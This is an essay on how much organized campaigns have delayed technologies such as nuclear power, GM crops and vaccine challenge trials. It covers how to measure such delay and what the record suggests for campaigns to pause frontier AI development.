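# How much organized campaigns have delayed technologies, and what that predicts for AI

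## What counts as a delay and how it is measured

People have organized against new technologies for more than two centuries, including labor-saving machines, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners. Some of these technologies reached some countries years late or never, while others spread at close to the pace their makers had planned. Advocacy groups now want governments to pause work on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and residents are fighting the data centers that train and run them. Past campaigns are the main evidence of how much such opposition delays a technology. Measuring their effect requires a definition of delay and an estimate of when the technology would have arrived if no one had campaigned against it, which nobody can observe.

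### What makes a campaign organized

An organized campaign is a sustained, coordinated effort to stop, slow or restrict a technology by people who do not make the decisions about it, such as residents, workers, scientists and advocacy groups. The sociologist Charles Tilly defined a campaign similarly in *Social Movements as Politics* (2004), as a set of collective claims that people make on some authority and that extends beyond any single event, so a one-time petition or mass meeting does not qualify. The authority can be a property owner as well as an official, so pressure on an electricity company counts, as does pressure on a parliament.

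*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of sociological research, counts lawsuits, lobbying and press conferences as campaigning, as well as marches. It leaves out public opinion, which can change policy by itself, and the lobbies of businesses and professions, whose members already have political power. A manufacturer that presses for a ban on a rival's product is not running a campaign in this sense, though it may ally with one.

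Regulation can delay a technology without any campaign, as when an agency restricts it on the advice of the agency's own engineers. If the agency acts because campaigners pushed it, the delay counts as the campaign's only to the extent that the agency would otherwise have left the technology alone. Many technologies also stall because they cost too much, or because buyers dislike them without any organized opposition. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, lists several odd cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog, including two whose explanations don't involve a campaign. Inventors in England neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars competed well in the American market in the 1900s but then lost it, on Maas's account because drivers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine and better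 for touring.

### Delay as the gap between two dates

The delay that a campaign causes is the date on which a technology reached a given level of use, minus the date on which it would have reached that level without the campaign:

D(q) = T₁(q) − T₀(q)

Here q is the level of use, such as 10 percent of households, T₁ is the date when use actually reached q, and T₀ is the date when it would have reached q without the campaign. Historians can often look up T₁, but they have to estimate T₀ because it is counterfactual.

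Economists already measure technological distance in years, which lets them compare tractors and computers on one scale. In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) took a country's use of a technology on a given date and measured how many years earlier the United States had last used it as intensively. Uruguay's electricity production per person in 1990 matched the American figure for 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had about as many personal computers per person as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

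But a usage lag compares two countries, whereas D compares a country with a counterfactual version of itself, and long lags between countries are common. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, puts the average adoption lag at 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries. A lag can arise without opponents. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), the economist Zvi Griliches reported that farmers in some parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1936, while some parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Seed companies had gone first to the markets where they expected the most profit, and southern experiment stations produced few important hybrids until the mid-1940s.

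Griliches also found that adoption almost everywhere followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it neared its final level, or ceiling. The starting date, speed and ceiling summarize such a curve. A campaign can affect any of the three, so it can cause several kinds of delay.

Without opposition, a hypothetical household device would reach 10 percent of homes in year 10, 50 percent in year 20 and 90 percent in year 30. Suppose a campaign delays its first safety approval by two years, and later disputes over permits halve the speed of adoption, so that the rise from 10 to 50 percent takes twenty years instead of ten.

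| Share of homes | Year without the campaign | Year with the campaign | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 2 years |
| 50% | 20 | 32 | 12 years |
| 90% | 30 | 52 | 22 years |

This campaign would seem a nuisance to an analyst who measured at 10 percent but a serious obstacle to one who measured at 50 percent. A delay can also shrink between those two points. A five-year moratorium, meaning a formal pause in approvals, might delay a technology by five years at the 10 percent mark but only two at the 50 percent mark, if suppliers prepare during the pause and buyers rush in when it ends.

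If the campaign instead lowers the ceiling, for example to 40 percent of homes, the device never reaches half of them and D(50%) has no finite value. In year 45, an analyst can give only a lower bound of 25 years for the delay at 50 percent. Most claims that a campaign stopped a technology for good are also lower bounds, because a later government can lift a ban that has stood for decades.

Campaigns also change what gets built. In *Contributions and Criticisms of Diffusion Research*, a chapter of *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), Everett Rogers faulted earlier researchers for treating a technology as fixed while it spread. Adopters often modify a technology, which Rogers called re-invention, or adopt it and later drop it. Suppose opponents of a chemical plant win a closed cooling system and the plant still opens on time. The campaign caused no delay if the analyst counts any chemical plant,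 but an endless one if the analyst counts only the original design. The analyst therefore has to define the technology before measuring the delay, and should report a change of design as a separate result.

### Project, national and frontier delay

Project delay is lost time at one site, such as a power plant or a data center. National delay is lost time in a technology's spread through one country or bloc. Frontier delay is lost time in developing the most advanced version of the technology anywhere in the world. People who argue about whether protest works often mean different kinds of delay.

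Two hypothetical firms in different countries are each trying to run the first wind turbine of a new, much larger class. Firm B is due to finish in 2029 and firm A in 2030. Residents near A's test site sue, delaying its opening until 2036, so the project delay is six years. A's home country buys its first such turbine from B instead, a year later than it would have got one from A, so the national delay at that very low level of use is one year. The frontier delay is zero, because B runs the world's first such turbine in 2029 with or without the lawsuit.

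If the order is reversed, so that A would have finished in 2029 and B in 2030, the same lawsuit delays the frontier by one year, because B still finishes in 2030. The delay is shorter if A moves its prototype to a port abroad and loses only a few months. Moving a blocked activity to a place that permits it is called relocation. Frontier delay is the earliest date on which anyone succeeds given the campaign, minus the earliest date on which anyone would have succeeded without it. A campaign that reaches only the leader can therefore delay the frontier by no more than the leader's lead, if the followers do not depend on the leader's work.

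National delays in a few large markets can eventually cause a frontier delay if keeping a technology out of use slows its improvement. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI development, argues that it does, because builders learn by building. Its main example is nuclear power.

### Ways to estimate what would have happened

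According to Amenta and colleagues, a researcher who claims that a movement had an impact must show that the outcome would not have happened without the movement. A slowdown usually has several causes, so the researcher must also estimate how much of it each one caused, a step called attribution.

One approach compares a place that had a strong campaign with similar places that had none. A more careful version, called synthetic control, uses a weighted average of several such places, chosen so that the average closely tracked the affected place before the campaign. The average's later path is the estimate of what would have happened without the campaign. The obvious risk is that the places may differ in ways unrelated to the campaign, as Alabama and Iowa did in Griliches's study. A less obvious problem is that projects may relocate. Suppose two neighboring countries would each have built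 twenty factories, but a campaign blocks all twenty in the first and ten of them move to the second. The comparison then shows a gap of thirty factories, although the first country lost twenty and the two together lost ten. If protesters in the second country copy the campaign, the comparison instead understates the loss.

An analyst with no good comparison can look for a sudden change in the affected place's own record, such as a year when costs began to rise or orders collapsed. The cause of the change may be hard to identify, because an accident, a rise in interest rates and a wave of lawsuits can all happen within two years of one another. Companies may also retreat before an expected ban takes effect, so that the decline begins before the ban and the ban appears to have had no effect.

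Natural experiments use chance events to separate a campaign's effect from other causes. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) tested whether protests cause political change or are only symptoms of a shift already under way. It used rainfall on April 15, 2009, the day of coordinated rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, because rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. According to *Do Protests Work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, rain on the day of a rally cut the later Republican vote share by about one percentage point. The same rainfall did not predict votes in 2008, before the rallies, and the effect of rain was smaller on almost all of 627 other dates.

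One such study, on the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, failed that kind of check. Rain in six of nine comparison periods also seemed to predict votes, so the reviewer set the study aside. (The reviewer had donated to a group that organizes protests for a pause in AI, and admitted hoping that protests work.) Hungerman and Moorthy came closest to measuring a physical outcome. They found more birth defects in the 1980s in counties where it had rained on the first Earth Day, in April 1970. They propose that rain made the demonstrations smaller, which weakened support for environmental protection and led to more pollution. None of these studies measured how long a technology was delayed. Rain changes turnout on one day, while a campaign against a reactor can last a decade, and its success may depend more on its lawyers than on the size of its protests.

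Project-by-project audits measure delay more directly. The auditor takes a list of projects, dates each stage and assigns the lost months to causes such as lawsuits, permits, financing and late equipment. But these causes can overlap. If a lawsuit holds up a plant for 24 months, and the owner also has no loan for 18 of them, removing the lawsuit would have saved only six months. An auditor who attributes all 24 months to the opponents makes their effect look four times as large as it was. Owners have some reason to encourage this mistake, since a lawsuit is a less embarrassing explanation than a lack of money. Audits also miss projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition.

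The remaining method is expert judgment, the only one available for many historical cases. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. The group's summary suggests that challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. It describes its own prose as "somewhat more confident than my beliefs" and gives as its biggest doubt whether any particular actor had enough to gain to be tempted to pursue the technology. This doubt affects T₀ directly, because if no company would have pursued the technology even without opposition, then opposition caused no delay. Experts can also choose the wrong cause. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car to taste, but an engineer might point to the batteries of the time.

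Since these methods fail in different ways, an estimate deserves more trust when two or three of them give similar answers.

### Which cases reach the record

Researchers tend to study large and famous campaigns, so even if every estimate were perfect, their average would make campaigns look stronger than they are. Amenta and colleagues examined 45 journal articles on the political effects of movements, covering 54 movements or movement organizations. Only 3 of the 24 analyses of the three most prominent American movements (labor, Black civil rights and feminism) found weak influence or none. Of the other 30 analyses, 13 found weak, no or negative influence.

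In *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, McAdam and Boudet (2012) started from a list of communities that developers had earmarked for risky energy projects, whether or not anyone there objected. They found very little opposition overall. Few collections of technology cases start from such a list. AI Impacts finds candidates for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier writing, and then chooses a promising one. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint can happen, but it cannot establish how often.

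The other distortion comes from technologies that people abandoned early. Rogers observed that successful innovations leave a record of adoption, while failed ones leave few traces. Similarly, Maas argues that weapons and other large projects that were never built end up in footnotes, and later readers assume they were never feasible. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need much more analysis. Leaving out such cases makes restraint look rarer than it was. It doesn't necessarily make campaigns look weaker, since cost or bureaucratic infighting may have ended most of these projects. The bias toward famous fights exaggerates the effect of campaigns, and the loss of early failures may hide some of it, but nobody knows the size of either error, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

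Measuring a delay also doesn't show whether it was good. Rogers complained that researchers habitually assumed an innovation should spread, and spread faster, and offered the bottle feeding of infants in poor countries as a counterexample. Companies promoted formula heavily in the 1960s and 1970s, and in many countries the share of babies fed by bottle rose from 5 percent to more than half. Rogers judged the consequences disastrous for most of the families that adopted it. A campaign that had delayed this spread by five years would have scored D = 5, the same as a rule that delayed a life-saving vaccine by five years.

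## Three views of what campaigns can do to a technology

People who study opposition to technology disagree about how much a campaign can achieve. Some believe that useful technologies arrive whatever opponents do. Others believe that societies often reject valuable technologies. A third group believes that the result depends on the country and on what people are opposing. Almost all accept that opposition can cause some delay, so they mostly disagree about how long the delay lasts and how much of the world it affects.

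### Useful technologies arrive anyway

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives largely determine which technologies humanity develops, and in what order. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They say each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and that these dependencies form a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. In their view, once the prerequisites for a technology exist, someone soon builds it, and if opponents stop one inventor, another takes over.

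Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in Britain that April. On one day in 1876, the US patent office received both Alexander Graham Bell's application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's notice of a nearly identical device. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and that single discoveries were the ones that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigated farms, street grids and currency after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

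When inventors are this close together, stopping one of them barely delays the invention. Without von Ohain's test, the first run of a jet engine would have come about a month later. But simultaneous invention is weaker evidence about campaigns that reach every inventor or that block a technology's use after its invention. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out things that people could have invented but didn't. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas points out that people had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a device that speeds up a hand loom, appeared in 1733.

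Barnett and colleagues concede that bans and regulation can delay a technology, but they deny that humanity can permanently forgo one that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They don't count nuclear power as a counterexample, because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do the same job for nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent it. They also cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They accept that human cloning seems to be a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage and that only one generation has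 passed since it became feasible.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion about general-purpose technologies in *The Coming Wave* (2023). These technologies spread across the economy and lead to further inventions, and Suleyman writes that for them "proliferation is the default." The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures. All three eventually had to adopt what they had kept out. Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception because they are hard to build. AI looks harder to contain, given growing nationalism, the open release of models and the money at stake.

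Though these bans eventually failed, they look fairly effective as delays. Printers in Europe were using movable type by the 1450s, so the Ottoman lag was more than 250 years. Rulers imposed these bans, so they are poor evidence of what campaigners can do, but they show that a technology can be inevitable and still arrive centuries late. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, thinks that military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies over the long run, but he accepts that particular groups have a good deal of freedom in the short run. Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, argues that people can still influence which technologies come first.

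### Societies often decline valuable technologies

Grace (2022) takes the opposite view in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Grace notes that nobody builds most possible machines because they are worthless, but that concern about safety or ethics also seems to have drastically slowed some valuable technologies, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace presents the economic value of the listed technologies as a guess.

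Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than people think, even when nobody is resisting them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This gap counts against the claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. It also suggests that some of the delay after a protest would have happened anyway.

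AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, has tried to estimate how much value societies gave up. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back over harms that would not soon fall on the decision-maker, such as risks to distant people. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives figures for the three cases that the group has investigated:

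| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that grew into national movements, and accidents |
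| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in total | Boards that review the ethics of research had little to gain by approving them |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and AI Impacts' own figures do not always agree. In its summary of the three studies, the group puts the cost of forgoing nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, above the range in the table. More important, the estimates describe gains to society, most of which no company could have collected. The group cannot tell whether the temptation anyone actually faced was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

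A technology can be restrained without a campaign. AI Impacts attributes much of the restraint on challenge trials to the incentives of regulators, who are blamed for approving something harmful but get little blame for blocking something good. Public anger at early trials helped create the ethics rules, but no movement had to mobilize against covid challenge trials in 2020 for those rules to hold them back.

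Maas's survey of abandoned technologies includes weapons, where the inevitability view should be strongest. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Maas concludes that there has been more restraint than rational self-interest would predict, and often more than people at the time expected. Barnett and colleagues can reply that the bomb exists and that nine countries have it. Both are right, because Maas is counting decisions by individual countries, while Barnett and colleagues are describing how far the technology has advanced anywhere.

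Maas traces the decision to worries about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few of these cases. Cost, political instability and infighting explain many of the others. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas thinks these features are weaker or absent in AI. In the forum version of the essay, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, Maas adds that restraint deserves further study as a strategy for AI, but does not yet favor it.

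### Results depend on conditions

If restraint happens in some places and not others, differences between those places may explain why. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares the movements against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. A political opportunity structure is the set of features of a political system that help or hinder a movement. The paper classifies each system as open or closed to demands from outsiders, and the state as strong or weak at carrying out policies once adopted. Sweden was open and strong, France closed and strong, the United States open and weak, and West Germany closed and weak.

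Delays were shorter where the state was stronger. Among reactors originally due between 1976 and 1980, the average delay by 1984 was 86 months in the United States and 56 in West Germany, but only 26 in Sweden and 16 in France. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes French protest as just as widespread. These delays are measured against the builders' schedules, so they include time lost to late equipment and financial trouble as well as to opposition. Lawsuits alone did not stop reactors. As of 1986, according to Kitschelt, no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a nuclear license.

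Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements* explains why weak states help opponents. Federalism, independent courts, fragmented agencies and referendums give outsiders access to decisions and make it hard for a government to act. Movements in such countries rarely get a new policy carried out, but they can often veto someone else's, which is usually all a campaign against a technology needs.

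The categories are hard to apply consistently. Kriesi, who looked only at formal institutions, classed Germany as fairly open because of its federalism and strong courts, whereas Kitschelt had classed it as closed. In a comparison of only four countries, reclassifying one can change the pattern. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb complained that researchers kept comparing the same few countries and ignoring public opinion and conflict among elites. Kolb compared 18 countries and found that both mattered, as did institutions and what the movement was asking for. Activists in Denmark, Ireland and Norway set out to prevent their country's first reactor, which threatened less past spending than closing an existing industry would have. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison, concludes that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough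 to change policy.

Calestous Juma, a Harvard scholar of technology policy, said in The Conversation's *When people become innovation's greatest threats* that people resist the loss of income, identity, worldview or power rather than novelty itself. His book *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) argues that tension often rises when people think a small group will collect the benefits while the risks spread widely. On this account, a technology's makers can reduce opposition by sharing the gains, and opponents are strongest where the losers are many or powerful. The book covers nine innovations: coffee, the printing of the Koran, margarine, farm machinery, alternating current, mechanical refrigeration, recorded sound, genetically modified crops and a genetically modified salmon (Bates 2016). All nine met resistance, but most are now ordinary, which people who think new technologies are inevitable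 could fairly cite as evidence.

Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in several AI protests, tried to find closer comparisons for AI in two studies published in 2023. Harrison rejected Suleyman's comparison with general-purpose technologies because individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a few large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. For the first study, Harrison therefore looked for technologies that were driven by similar commercial or geopolitical forces, opposed for similar reasons (above all, fear of catastrophe) and subject to protests that might have made a difference. The six cases were geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, ozone-damaging refrigerants and propellants, and genetically modified crops.

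Harrison scored the influence of protest as the probability of an outcome with the protests minus its probability without them. The estimates were 10 to 30 percentage points for Germany's exit from nuclear power, 30 to 50 for Europe's de facto moratorium on approving new genetically modified crops, and 1 to 15 for Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons program. An earlier version subtracted the probability without protests from 100 percent, as if protests had made the outcome certain. Harrison changed the definition after a reader pointed out that this exaggerated the protests' effect.

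These scores are informed guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on most of the cases and warned of possible mistakes in all of them. The choice of cases also favors protests that mattered. Each score is a probability, so an analyst has to multiply it by the length of the delay at stake to get an expected delay. For example, protests that raise the chance of a three-year moratorium by 40 percentage points cause an expected delay of 1.2 years.

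The second study was more thorough. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the European crop protests, surveyed six expert historians and then asked whether protest could bring about a pause in AI led by the United States alone. Harrison concluded that it could, but that it would be hard in the short run. In Europe, small protests had overcome a rich industry with the help of events that alarmed the public without being disasters, such as the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The public was already worried about AI too. But the crop campaigners had allies in government, while Harrison found no party in power that supported an AI pause in 2023, and this outweighed the reasons for optimism. Harrison spent only about ten more hours on the lessons for AI, so the study's history is better supported than its forecast.

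### Four questions that divide the views

The three views differ on what caused a slowdown. Barnett and colleagues think nuclear power was easy to restrict because it had cheap substitutes, while Kitschelt gives more weight to political institutions. If orders were already falling before opposition grew, or fell just as much where there was none, that would support the inevitability view. The restraint view requires cases in which a particular company or government held back despite still having a lot to gain. Under the conditional view, similar protests against similarly priced projects should cause longer delays where opponents have more veto points, meaning permits, courts, votes or budget decisions they can use to stop a project.

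The three views also differ on whether a local delay becomes a frontier delay. If blocked work moves abroad and the most advanced version still arrives on time, campaigns have only changed where the technology develops. Supporters of restraint expect wider effects because countries can copy one another's caution without an explicit agreement. Grace's example is human cloning, which different countries have barely pursued. If conditions matter most, frontier delays should be common only where few places can do the work or where the followers depend on the leader.

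Duration is harder to use as a test, because someone who believes in inevitability can always say that a delayed technology will arrive later. The inevitability view is testable only if it gives a date by which the technology should arrive. Short delays for technologies that offer large, immediate advantages, like the five-year delay for encryption, would support it. A ban that held for several decades on something feasible and profitable would support the restraint view. The best evidence for the conditional view would be delays that end soon after a specific change, such as a change in the party in power or the price of a substitute.

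The remaining question is whether rivalry cancels a delay. Grace tests the usual assumption with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. In that game, building is always better. Grace then supposes that any building also carries a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, which costs each side 10. One side's expected payoffs become:

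| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Now each side does best by copying the other. If *p* is the chance of disaster, building against a cautious rival is worth 9 − 20*p*, so holding back is better once *p* exceeds 45 percent. Against a rival that builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p*, so holding back is better only above 90 percent. Grace made up the payoffs, so the thresholds are not estimates for AI, but they show that rivals can still hold back if both believe the danger is large and each expects the other to stop. The inevitability view gains support if governments drop restrictions as soon as a competitor advances. Rivals independently keeping restrictions despite a real disadvantage to themselves would be evidence for restraint. The conditional view allows either outcome, depending on how dangerous and how decisive each government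 thinks the technology is, so its supporters would have to measure those beliefs before the governments act.

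## How much protest and how much cost slowed nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-documented case in which either a campaign or rising costs could explain a slowdown. Companies announced more than 200 nuclear projects in the United States between 1954 and 1996 but completed barely half of them (Aldrich and Berndt 2016, replication data for *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?*). American plants finished in the 1960s usually took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s construction usually took 150 to 200 months (Pielke, *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*). Over the same period, opposition grew from a few local disputes into a national movement. But growth in electricity demand also slowed, interest rates rose, and in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Opponents probably delayed a typical contested American plant by one to three years,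 and they stopped a few plants outright, but most of the American slowdown had other causes.

### How opponents added time

An American electric utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. People with an interest in a plant could join the hearings as intervenors and raise objections. Anyone could file the papers, but a full challenge required lawyers and expert witnesses and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

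Cohen, in *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), examined 116 reactors for which utilities sought construction permits between 1966 and 1974. Of the 92 cases decided before 1977, a third had well-funded opponents and 18 percent had no opponents. Opponents won a major concession on only 4 of their 103 objections about safety or the environment. But reviews took much longer when opponents raised certain subjects, even among applications filed in the same year.

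| Subject of the objection | Added months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, such as a failure of emergency cooling | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| Quality control, evacuation and security | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Adequacy of the environmental review | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety in normal operation, such as routine radiation | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Environmental damage, such as warming of rivers | −2.2 | 2.9 |
| Procedure, such as claims that the board was biased | −3.7 | 2.9 |

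The standard error measures the uncertainty of each estimate. The last three estimates are too small to distinguish from zero, so they do not show that legal maneuvering slowed the permits. A plant that drew the first three objections would have waited about 25 months longer than an uncontested one. Cohen concluded that these delays came mainly from the regulators' own doubts about reactor safety. If so, the staff might have spent some of those months on the same questions even without intervenors, so 25 months may overstate the opposition's effect.

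On the other hand, comparing plants within one year misses delays that hit every plant at once. Nobody contested the Tennessee Valley Authority's 1974 application for its Hartsville plant, but the project still lost about three months when the NRC suspended all permits because of a court ruling that grew out of interventions elsewhere.

The most important lawsuit concerned the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. In 1971 its local opponents won a ruling that the AEC had to write its own environmental impact statement for each plant. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average. Applications already under review took 40 months, and later ones took 33. The ruling can't account for the whole difference of 19 to 26 months, because reviews had been getting longer since the late 1960s. Licensing did not stop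 completely after the ruling, since Cohen's sample includes nine construction permits from 1972, although Benson repeats an earlier historian's statement that it stopped for 18 months.

State governments also took part. Benson found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a state's participation was associated with a 9 percent longer wait for an operating license. That is about four months on a 46-month review, the average for plants under review at the time of the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

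Opponents also pressed for new safety rules, which could force a utility to redesign a plant it was already building. After the Union of Concerned Scientists criticized emergency cooling systems, the AEC held 18 months of hearings, and an alliance of 60 groups took part. The AEC then applied its new standards even to reactors that already had licenses. The owner of Indian Point 1 in New York shut the plant down rather than install an expensive new system.

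When a rule changed during construction, engineers had to redraw plans, workers tear out finished parts and inspectors check the replacements. The number of engineering standards for nuclear equipment rose from 400 in 1970 to 1,800 in 1978, according to *Economics of nuclear power* (Touran 2020). Touran reports that retrofits raised the capital cost of plants by about 28 percent on average. Regulations unrelated to Three Mile Island caused half of that increase, the accident caused 12 percent and the utilities' own improvements caused 38 percent. Regulation, including the rules that followed the accident, therefore added about 17 percent to the cost of a plant. Campaigners didn't cause all of that, since regulators also learned from experience. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, for example, led to new fire protection rules.

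Occupying a site rarely stopped work for long in the United States. At Seabrook, New Hampshire, police arrested more than 1,400 occupiers in 1977. Construction there stopped for more than half a year, but according to a 1978 article on the Cato Institute's website, this was because federal agencies passed the case back and forth. Protests could still reduce a utility's income. Benson cites research by Fremeth, Holburn and Piazza, who found that state regulators allowed utilities lower returns after protests near their plants.

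### What two lost years cost

Delay raises the cost of a plant even if nobody redesigns anything, because the owner owes interest on the money already spent and has no electricity to sell. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at the start of each of six years and opens its plant at the end of the sixth. At an interest rate of *r*, its debt on opening day, in billions of dollars, is:

(1 + r)⁶ + (1 + r)⁵ + (1 + r)⁴ + (1 + r)³ + (1 + r)² + (1 + r)

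At 10 percent the debt comes to $8.5 billion, of which $2.5 billion is interest. If a dispute over the operating license then keeps the finished plant idle for two years, the whole debt grows by a factor of 1.1², or 1.21, to $10.3 billion. The same two years cost less if they come earlier:

| When the plant loses two years | Debt at 5% interest | Debt at 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $7.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
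| Before any borrowing | $7.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
| After the third $1 billion loan | $7.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| After the plant is finished | $7.9 billion | $10.3 billion |

A campaign does the most financial damage by stopping a plant after the owner has spent the money to build it. High interest rates make the damage worse. A two-year delay at the end of construction adds 10 percent to the debt at a 5 percent interest rate and 21 percent at a 10 percent rate, so about half of the 21 percent is due to the higher rate. There is no single correct way to divide this cost between the protesters and the central bank.

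Permit delays cost money because utilities had already paid for land and early work and sometimes had to buy replacement power. In 1979 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each month of construction permit delay added about a third of one percent to the construction cost. Cohen's estimate was over two-thirds of one percent. At these rates, a two-year delay would add between 8 and 16 percent.

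### Falling demand, bad management and Three Mile Island

An extra 16 percent would not have ruined most projects if customers had needed the power. But American electricity use grew by only 2 to 3 percent a year in the decade after the 1973 oil crisis, down from about 7 percent before it. A utility planning ten years ahead at the old rate expected to need 97 percent more electricity, but at 2.5 percent a year it needed only 28 percent more. Davis (2018), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 4*, writes that many utilities ordered too many plants for this reason, including one at Satsop, Washington, that its owner never finished. In New York, environmentalists argued at the Nine Mile Point 2 hearing that saving energy could replace the reactor. They lost, but soon afterward the utility postponed the plant by a year because demand had fallen.

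By the 1980s many utilities were abandoning half-built reactors. Benson blames high interest rates, lower forecasts of demand and construction costs far above budget. He quotes one anti-nuclear lawyer who thought the movement had played a small part: "We were gnats flying around the giant's head."

Construction was also going badly. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of one standard American reactor design, using a federal database with 61 categories of expense. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase in overnight cost, which is the cost of building a plant excluding interest. According to earlier interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because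 poor management left them without tools and materials or let crews from different trades get in one another's way.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then modeled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost growth between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and procedures that interfered directly with work on the site. Safety rules may also have contributed to the redesigns and low morale behind some of the rest, so their total share could be higher than 30 percent. But the building made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and the model does not separate rules that campaigners won from rules that regulators would have written anyway.

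The accident at Three Mile Island slowed nuclear power further. The NRC issued no new licenses until February 1980, and the speed at which workers installed steel and concrete fell sharply between 1979 and 1980. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline the accident caused. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. But *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) points out that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident. The accident therefore can't have started the decline, though it may have prevented a recovery.

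Two studies suggest opposition still mattered. Coal plants faced the same interest rates and weak demand as nuclear plants but much less protest. According to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), nuclear plants cost more in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Interest rates and demand alone don't easily explain this difference, although such states may also have had stricter regulators or more expensive labor.

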